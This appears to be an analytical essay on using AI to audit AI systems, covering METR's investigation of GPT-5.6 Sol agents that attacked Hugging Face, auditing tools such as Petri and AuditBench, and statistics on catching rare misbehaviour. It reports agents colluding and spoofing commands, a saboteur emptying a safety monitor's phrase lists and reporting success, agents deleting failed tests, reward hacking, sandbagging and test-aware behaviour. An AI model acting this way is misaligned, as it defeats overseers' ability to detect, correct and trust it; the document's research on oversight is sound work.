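METR also says that it had no protection against an AI analyst that set out to deceive it. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, knowing that it was outside their task, and the investigators thought that reading about agents who helped each other might encourage the model to do the same. They noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra said the team doesn't believe the model deceived it but can't confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, treated the dependence on AI as the main news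 of the report.

A person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, so the investigators are less confident in this account than in accounts of simpler incidents, which people can investigate by hand. They still think they could not have done the work without AI in the time they had.

The errors justify discounting the findings, but they are a weak reason to exclude AI, since a person working without it would have needed decades. They also raise doubts about how much supervision there was. The investigators set the questions, read the surfaced passages and took responsibility for the conclusions, but they write that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent". For much of the reading, the agents worked more like auditing agents than supervised assistants, although they examined records and didn't run tests on a model. Anyone who uses this example to argue for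 supervised assistance has to admit that three people could not properly supervise that much work in six days.

### What people could have learned from a sample

It is fairer to compare AI assistance with people who choose carefully what to read and use ordinary software to find it. The 65-year figure is not a fair measure of what a human-only investigation would need, because it assumes that people would read all 1,300 transcripts, which nobody proposes.

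Ordinary software already supplied some of the main facts. OpenAI got the figure of roughly 1,200 agents from a plain text search for the board's location. Fixed text-matching rules did much of the sorting of the 1.2 million entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. AI helped the investigators write the rules, but a programmer could have written similar ones.

People could even have read all 63,000 messages. The ones that METR quotes are a line or two of capital letters and abbreviations. At 100 tokens per message, reading them all would take about 315 hours, or 13 working days for three people. They could also have read the full transcripts of four key agents: the one that started the board, the one that handed out hundreds of assignments, the one that found working Hugging Face credentials, and the one that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. At 100 hours per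 transcript, that adds 17 working days. Three people could therefore have read the messages and these transcripts in about six weeks, and they would probably have understood the four agents better than the analysis agents did.

This plan has two difficulties. It needs thirty days on site, but OpenAI gave six, and the messages are hard to understand without knowing what the sender was doing at the time. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

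A random sample would have shown how common the main behaviours were. Apollo's planned team at OpenAI could read 40 transcripts of this length in its 4,000 hours. More than half the agents joined the Hugging Face attack, so a sample of that size would almost certainly have included some that did. Spoofed commands appeared in about 7% of transcripts, so the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one transcript with them. It is less certain that the readers would have recognised the spoofing, although METR calls the examples it found obvious.

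A sample of 40 transcripts would probably miss rare behaviour. If between three and six transcripts in the full set contain an agent that thought about warning a human, the sample has only a 9–17% chance of including one. The sample also could not show that no agent had given a warning, because finding no cases in 40 transcripts would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 90 cases in the full set.

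The AI sweep covered the full set, but its result depends on how well the model read it, which people can test only to a limited extent. Suppose they took 300 random 5,000-token passages that the AI had not flagged, spent 15 minutes on each, and found nothing it should have flagged. After 75 hours they could say with 95% confidence that the AI had missed something in no more than 1% of such passages. A record of 2.6 billion tokens has about 520,000 passages of that length, so there could still be some 5,000 misses. A check of this kind would expose a model that often overlooks a behaviour, but it would be very unlikely to expose one that had overlooked or hidden a single warning.

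Hall and Thompson similarly conclude from their tests of AI graders that the models are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not yet dependable when nearly every case must be caught. This is awkward for supporters of AI assistance, because people most need help with rare behaviour, where the AI's answer is hardest to confirm. People can also measure common behaviour by reviewing a sample themselves, though less precisely.

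AI assistance added most where the evidence was scattered over many transcripts. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to the same coordinating agent, often through several others. To establish that, the team had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them, across hundreds of transcripts. A person reading 40 full transcripts would see many orders without learning where they came from. If future misconduct by AI systems also involves large groups, auditors will need to trace such links, and human sampling is poorly suited to that.

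### What OpenAI supplied

The investigators depended on OpenAI for the building, the data, the model, free credits and processing limits. METR says OpenAI's removal of the model's cyber safety filters was crucial to the work.

Critics of the investigation, some of whom praised the investigators, objected to several of these terms. They thought the team was too small and the questions were too narrow. The agreement did not cover the agents' earlier message boards or their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, and how training had produced such behaviour. The investigators could not run experiments on the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

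Critics also objected to OpenAI's power to remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. Some critics argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and that OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny without giving up control. They also said that using one of the participating models as the analyst may have been tolerable this time, but would fail completely if models really were conspiring.

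METR concedes many of the facts behind these complaints, most of which are known because its report lists them. In its defence, it took no payment beyond the credits. It states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It stresses that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let its researchers answer questions during a busy period, and twice invited the team back when the evidence proved incomplete. It believes the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind.

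That fairly describes how OpenAI behaved, but it doesn't answer the objection that everything depended on OpenAI's willingness to behave that way. Most of the objections, though, have little to do with AI assistance. Three people working without AI would have faced the same dates, seven questions and redactions. They would also have depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, which mattered a great deal because, until the third visit, the team was working from a set that covered about 30% of the attack.

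Using AI also made the team dependent on the model, the credits, the rate limits and the filters. The rate limits were probably the least serious of these. At the original 40 million tokens a minute, twelve readings of the full record would have taken at least 13 hours instead of 80 minutes, which would have been inconvenient but manageable on a two-day visit. The choice of model matters more. Critics asked whether the team could have also used a model from another company. A second model might have missed different things, and people could have used disagreements between the two to decide where to look.

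Outsiders could run that comparison themselves if they had the transcripts. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) has since argued for more openness of this kind in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes further than the science supports, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She thinks safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Publishing the full transcripts would reveal working attack methods and details that OpenAI regards as trade secrets. But a second group with secure access could repeat the twelve sweeps with a different model within days, without relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's findings.

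## The case for audits run mostly by AI agents

Repeating an analysis with another model is practical only because AI agents do the reading. Developers of auditing agents want the same advantage when testing the audited model itself. Anthropic argued for this in July 2025, when it introduced three such agents, and cited the shortage of expert time as one reason.

Human audits are also hard to validate. Researchers can test auditors with an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few of them for good statistics. An agent starts every run with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat a game hundreds of times and count how often the agent finds the fault.

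On this view, agents should write the test scenarios, run them and grade the results, while people choose the topics and review what the agents flag. Anthropic, which builds such tools, still has researchers read the transcripts, and has found the tools most valuable when they do so carefully.

### One audit with Petri

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs and a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now develop it, so outside auditors can use it without relying on a developer's private software. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri uses three language models. The auditor designs and conducts the test, the target is the model under examination, and the judge scores the result. The three can come from different companies.

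A test begins with a seed, a short written instruction. Petri comes with more than 170 of them, including one that tests whether the target will flatter a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent a user and write a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. It then talks to the target as that user. If the target tries to use a tool, such as a file search, the auditor makes up the output. When the target pushes back, the auditor can rewind to an earlier message and try something else. By default, a conversation lasts at most 30 turns.

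The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and awareness of being tested. It explains each score and cites the relevant messages. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score, opens the worst ones and follows the citations to check whether the judge was right. A run through all the seeds usually takes a few hours and yields over 6,000 scores.

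Without Petri, a researcher would have to build the fake e-mails and tools by hand, run the models and read every transcript. Anthropic says that with Petri, trying out a new idea takes minutes of hands-on work. That makes more elaborate experiments practical. In one, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, hid evidence of wrongdoing among routine documents, and watched whether the models reported it to outsiders. It then tested seven models while changing one element of the story at a time. Removing the models' explicit freedom to act reduced reporting the most.

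Petri covers many behaviours with a few conversations on each. A companion tool, Petri Bloom, generates a suite of tests for one behaviour and runs them with Petri's auditor and target. An audit team could use Petri to discover that a coding model sometimes deletes tests it can't pass, and Petri Bloom to measure how often it does so.

Anthropic's investigator agent examines a single model in more depth. It can chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which give clues to the concepts the model is using internally. In one run, those clues led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed. Outside auditors can work the same way only if the developer gives them the training data and access to the model's internals.

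### The first auditing games

The investigator's main test was an auditing game that human teams had already played. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Three of four human teams found the hidden goal. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, which illustrates Anthropic's complaint about validation.

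On the same model, a single run of the investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. That is less than many independent runs should achieve, since just four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). Either the parallel runs kept making the same mistakes, or the combining agent missed correct answers. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so even 42% may be too high for an unfamiliar model.

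The other two agents had easier tasks. One built tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. The other, a forerunner of Petri, held hundreds of conversations and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

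### AuditBench

These results are old for this field, and the investigator's came from a single planted fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. After the stronger one, models confessed in response to only 1–2% of prompts.

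The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. The team tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set. This came to 11,648 runs, far more than human teams could do.

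| What the agent could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus sampling of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat plus any one of these three techniques, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus results from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
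| Chat plus a tool that pushes the target's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools have the target continue a raw piece of text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply whose first words the auditor has chosen. For example, some targets that praised only Anthropic's researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

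The techniques helped only when a second model generated a wide range of prompts and returned all the results. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. For example, agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of those that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Some agents had the right evidence but misread it. One target became peppier as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents attributed it to sycophancy. Fixation on early ideas was therefore still a problem in 2026, at least for a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may depend less on such help.

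AuditBench is better for comparing tools than for estimating how reliable an audit is. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If the agent raised ten suspicions about a model with nothing wrong, someone would have to investigate them all. The benchmark doesn't measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged.

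### What a person added in two hours

A smaller experiment did include healthy models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two that were not saboteurs. Anthropic's internal version of Petri tested all five with the company's usual settings, generating about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

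He got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. The agent's summary reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three.

The agent had the evidence for the other two. It almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but the sabotage was missing from the overall report and didn't stand out in the averages, because all five models misbehaved erratically. Bowman found most of the examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of deceptive phrases, so that the monitor would never detect anything, and reported the problem solved.

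Treutlein and colleagues conclude that these audits still need a person. But the human work took only two hours for five models, so the result also supports having agents do most of the work. The agent's failure may be fixable, since a report could list the worst transcripts instead of averaging across all of them. The researchers add that the scores alone would have exposed all the saboteurs if the healthy models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. This doesn't show that the method catches a model that hides its intentions, because nobody had trained these saboteurs to avoid detection.

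### How developers divide the work now

Developers already rely on agents for much of the testing of their own models. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one of Anthropic's recent cards, the alignment assessment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends, includes informal reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal use, a review of training data, an automated behavioural audit, and Claude's own review of the assessment.

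Anthropic's headline alignment results come from an automated audit. On that audit, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date and reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than an earlier model. According to an online summary of the method, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. People still write the scenarios, but one model conducts the conversations and another scores them.

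OpenAI also uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, alongside fixed tests and monitoring of its models in training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Agents do much of the testing at both companies, but other evidence can contradict their findings. An employee who has used a model for a week may notice something that none of the 1,150 scenarios covers.

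### Planted faults and natural ones

Success rates from auditing games matter only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted faults may be easier to find. They introduced each one through a short period of extra training, which changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse.

The agents' success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over the tools, agents found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned them from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They found 22.2% of the same 14 behaviours in the hardest group, which had learned them from example conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is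 more like a frontier model with a real fault, so neither figure is a good estimate of what an audit would catch.

Natural faults can also be easier to find than planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of overselling success, and about 2% severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format and then reported the conversion complete.

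When a fault appears in 2% of conversations, the number of test conversations matters more than the auditor's ingenuity. If test conversations resembled real ones, a person who ran 50 would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one case, and an agent that ran 2,300 would produce about 46 cases. If a fault appeared only once in 10,000 conversations, 2,300 tests would have just a 21% chance of producing a case, so an auditor would have to seek out the situations that provoke it.

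Agents are good at searching for such situations, but only where someone directs them to look. Many of Petri's standard seeds involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. In AuditBench, agents that read Petri's results were better at recognising models that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone), but worse at recognising models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). People who write their own tests have blind spots too, but a set of seeds shared by the whole industry would give every audit the same blind spots.

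Searching also makes the results harder to interpret. An auditor that rewinds and rephrases until the target misbehaves has shown that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Anthropic gives a similar warning about a search aimed at interesting failures. The resulting scenarios often contain details tailored to the models in the search, so a different model may look better only because nobody found the version that would make it fail. To compare models fairly, auditors need a fixed set of scenarios that they didn't tune on any of the models being compared.

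### When the target recognises the test

The 2,300 sessions are useful only if the target behaves in them as it would in real use, and it may not if an invented company looks invented. In Anthropic's whistleblowing experiment, some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Petri includes a filter that rejects unrealistic messages from the auditor, but it is off by default.

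OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI reported. This awareness seems to affect what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures from the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of the automated audit's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

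An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempts models to do so. The rate fell to 7% when an added line said that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is typical, though, an audit whose scenarios Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating about fivefold.

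In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar moments of real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

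The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test was about behaviour. If models respond mainly to what a test appears to measure, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect at work. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so auditors can't correct for it by discounting every good result.

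Auditors also can't rely on models to mention when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that when UK AISI tested the older Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and written about it less.

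### Who the target thinks it is talking to

A model may also adjust its behaviour to the person it believes is testing it. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes the Transluce experiment on user identity, published in August 2026. The researchers presented Claude models with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The questions were unrelated to the user's identity.

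With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was much stronger for some individuals, and was largest overall for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case. With Askell, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues stress that these differences imply nothing about the people themselves and are almost certainly an accident of training.

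A follow-up test used Askell's name with 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users. The newest GPT and Claude models hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the effect.

Auditing agents usually invent names and companies, so their tests would not reveal a model that behaves differently towards a particular politician or executive. An auditor could use real names, but there are far too many to try them all. The measured effects are also mostly small, and the team found none in a pilot where models judged whether transcripts contained reward hacking. The team suspects that clear-cut tasks leave less room for such shifts.

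### Would tests by people avoid these problems?

Human testers may have the opposite problem with identity. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shows the model the e-mail address of the user's account, so an evaluator who logs in with a work address from a safety organisation may get more cautious answers than a customer would. In the Transluce experiment, even invented people at AI organisations had an effect in that direction, though a weaker one. Auditors can reduce the problem by using neutral accounts or by running the same test under several identities, which is easier if an agent conducts the test.

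Models can also recognise tests written by humans. Humans wrote the 1,150 scenarios in Anthropic's audit. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that his team first saw a model spontaneously recognise its tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, in 1–2% of cases, and that such recognition has begun to interfere with the team's work. In the Transluce study, Claude remarked on being in a test most often, in 4% of trials, when the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam. Human experts wrote these very hard questions, which sound like exam questions whoever asks them.

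A person with enough time can probably still build a more convincing simulated office than Petri can, with consistent files, plausible colleagues and matching tool outputs. Neither AuditBench nor the sabotage experiment compared the realism of human-written and AI-written scenarios, so the size of this advantage is unknown. But a person can't build many of these offices, and may have to reuse them long enough for a model to learn about them in training.

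OpenAI's alternative is to use real conversations, so nobody has to invent a user. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each one, and let the new model continue from there. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools, and reports that it has revealed blind spots in ordinary tests. An outside auditor could use it only if the developer shared those conversations, which raises the confidentiality problem again. The method is also a poor way to study situations that haven't arisen yet, such as a model with an administrator's password learning that it will soon be replaced.

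Someone has to invent the scenario for those situations, but auditors can at least measure how much recognising the test affects the target's behaviour. They can run the scenario with and without a line that reveals the test, as peralice did, or with the test's purpose stated correctly and incorrectly, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the target's behaviour changes, they know not to trust its good conduct in that scenario. If it doesn't change, they have learned less, because a model that had already recognised the test would behave the same way in both versions.

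## Whether AI assistance finds more of the real problems

However auditors obtain their transcripts, somebody has to recognise the misbehaviour in them. How much AI helps depends on what the auditors want to know. When they look for sabotage, they need to catch nearly every case, because a single missed transcript could be the one that matters. If they want to know how often a coding agent exaggerates its success, they can miss many cases, provided they can estimate how many.

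### METR's labelled transcripts

Researchers can measure how much a checker misses only if they already know which transcripts are bad. In October 2025, METR published MALT, a collection of transcripts for this purpose. METR had begun using language models to look for cheating in its own evaluations and had no reliable way to tell how well this worked.

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, which worked as agents on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 and found nothing wrong in 1,014. Another 171 show behaviour of concern that nobody had asked for, including 103 cases of reward hacking. METR staged the remaining 1,505. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to behave in ways that suggest sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Another model then deleted every mention of the instruction from the written reasoning, so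 that the behaviour looked unprompted. Nobody individually reviewed the other 8,229 transcripts. METR presumes they are harmless and expects to be wrong about 6% of them.

In METR's test, an AI checker read each transcript in sections and scored it from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking or sandbagging. Auditors have to choose the score at which a transcript counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless transcripts. METR looked at cut-offs that flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, roughly as many false alarms as its staff could investigate during an evaluation. At those cut-offs, the best checkers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

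Hiding the agent's written reasoning from the checker had little effect on detection of reward hacking, which is usually visible in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. When an agent deliberately gives a wrong answer, its written reasoning may be the only evidence that the error was intentional.

Some of the missed problems weren't subtle. One agent, asked to speed up a program, altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The checker, OpenAI's small o4-mini model, scored this transcript 0 and attributed the gains to "valid algorithmic optimizations".

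These catch rates are hard to apply to a real audit. The 87% rate for reward hacking is based on about 100 natural cases, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79% to 92%. METR found no natural cases of severe sandbagging, and says the staged ones are often obvious. A capable model could sandbag by performing like a weaker one. When one team working with the AI Security Institute trained models to do this, another team couldn't identify them by reading their outputs.

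The way METR found the natural cases may also make the checkers look better than they are. Staff searched for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used some AI classification. They could easily have missed a transcript with a plausible score and none of those words. The 87% is therefore a share of the reward hacking that somebody had already found, and the share of all reward hacking could be lower.

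### The same test a year later

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. The models missed some trickier cases.

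The improvement may owe little to the newer models. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a figure of 98% for reward hacking and attributes it to GPT-5. GPT-5 was also METR's best checker a year earlier, when the top score was 87%. If the summary is right, the same model did much better on what was meant to be the same test. METR released only about two-thirds of its transcripts, so Hall and Thompson probably used a different set of cases. With so few natural examples, the change in cases could explain much of the gap between the scores.

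Detection of sandbagging hardly improved. OpenTools reports a range of 71–81%, and METR's best checker had earlier reached 78%. Over the same period, AI checkers became much better at finding faults visible in the text. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on errors in policy research papers, and the best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026.

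A likely reason for the contrast is that some sandbagging transcripts contain too little evidence for a better reader to help much. METR suggests comparing a model's performance across many tasks instead. The AI Security Institute had more success with tools that examine a model's internals.

### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Even a 5% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because it applies to all the harmless transcripts, which are the great majority in most records. For example, if auditors have 100,000 transcripts and nearly all are harmless, a checker that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise almost 5,000 false alarms.

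| | If 2% are bad | If 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 1,800 | 90 |
| Missed | 200 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are real | 27% | 1.8% |

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study. A 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% or 4% of the transcripts were bad.

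The flags are useful despite the figures in the last column. People who read all 5,085 flagged transcripts would find 90 bad ones, compared with about five expected in 5,085 transcripts chosen at random. Flagging therefore lets them find roughly 18 times as many bad transcripts for the same amount of reading, and the ratio is the same if they have time to read only a tenth as many transcripts.

Reviewing the flagged transcripts at thirty minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, well over half the hours that Apollo's planned team at OpenAI will have. Even then the team couldn't call the record clean, because ten bad transcripts would remain among the 94,915 without a flag. Lowering the cut-off for flagging to catch those ten would add false alarms. Because of this trade-off, Hall and Thompson consider the models they tested unsuitable where nearly every case matters. METR's checkers also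 rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which makes the cut-off hard to adjust finely.

Auditors can reduce false alarms by narrowing what counts as misbehaviour. In Zhang's study of real coding sessions, misbehaviour counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to users. Claude Fable drafted the detailed criteria and the researchers revised them by hand. The AI judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, after rounding, which means at most one session. Its false-positive rate on similar sessions is therefore unlikely to exceed about 0.13%. At a rate of 0.1%, the last column of the table would show 100 false alarms instead of 4,995. But strict criteria also miss real cases that are less blatant, which are the kind to expect from a model that hides its misbehaviour.

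A second checker could also go through the first one's flags. If the two made independent mistakes, 81 real cases and about 250 false alarms would remain in the rarer example. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to share errors, so the actual reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

Training an AI auditor to find more problems can increase false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded auditors for concerning results, and the auditors learned to manufacture them. The researchers had to include targets with no planted fault to keep the false-positive rate low.

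### Estimating how common a behaviour is

People can estimate how often a behaviour occurs without using AI. If they read 500 random transcripts and none shows the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in at most about 0.6% of all the transcripts, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of finding none in the sample (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the sample is truly random and that the readers recognise the behaviour. However, 0.6% of 100,000 transcripts is still 600. To lower the limit to 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 transcripts and find no instances.

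An AI checker can read all 100,000, but auditors can't take its count at face value. In the 2% example it flags 6,700 transcripts when only 2,000 are bad. Auditors who know its error rates can correct for this:

Share that is bad = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In this case the correction gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%, which is right. It fails when the behaviour is rare. If 0.1% of the transcripts are bad, the checker flags 5.085% of the record. Auditors who believe its false-positive rate is 4.9%, when it is 5%, will estimate that 0.2% are bad, double the true share. If they believe it is 5.1%, their estimate falls below zero. To measure the false-positive rate that precisely, people would have to check around 180,000 harmless transcripts, more than the record contains.

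Auditors get a better estimate by having people read some transcripts that the AI flagged and some that it didn't. In the 2% example, reading 250 of each and weighting the results by the size of each group gives an estimate with a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points. Reading 500 at random gives an error of 0.6 points, and people would need to read about 1,800 random transcripts to match the smaller error. The method stays sound even if the AI is worse than expected, because the estimate comes from people's own reading of both groups and the AI only reduces how much they need to read. Hall and Thompson's favourable view of AI for measuring prevalence is best supported when auditors use it this way.

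Even a perfect checker can assess only the transcripts it receives. Zhang's rates of about 2% for severe monitor evasion and severe overselling come from public sessions. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1% respectively, though the users, tasks and models may all have differed. A developer that supplied only the sessions with the fewest problems could make a behaviour look twenty times rarer than it is.

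### Reviewers with and without AI

High detection rates for AI checkers don't establish that auditors find more problems with AI than without it. Some of the closest evidence comes from code review, because faults that reviewers missed are often discovered later.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs that had each introduced a bug, and 800 more from a company's private code. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the change went in, and the rest were found only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and could make five comments on each change, identified 80% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64% of those found later. The 64% is more interesting because those bugs had got past whatever review the change received.

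The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so the other comments could all be wrong. Performance fell by as much as a quarter on the private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find. A frontier developer's internal records probably resemble that private code more than they resemble a popular open-source project. Some AI reviewers treated misleading descriptions or code comments as accurate, much as METR's analysis agents adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

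Yang and colleagues also summarise an earlier controlled study in which expert developers who were given an AI-written review found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. The same could happen to an audit team working through a long list of flags.

Newer models might do better. On Yang and colleagues' open-source cases, the best detection rate rose from 48% to 72% in five months of 2026. But if people focus on what the AI flags, better detection solves only part of the problem, because serious faults that the AI misses may get less human attention than they would have without it.

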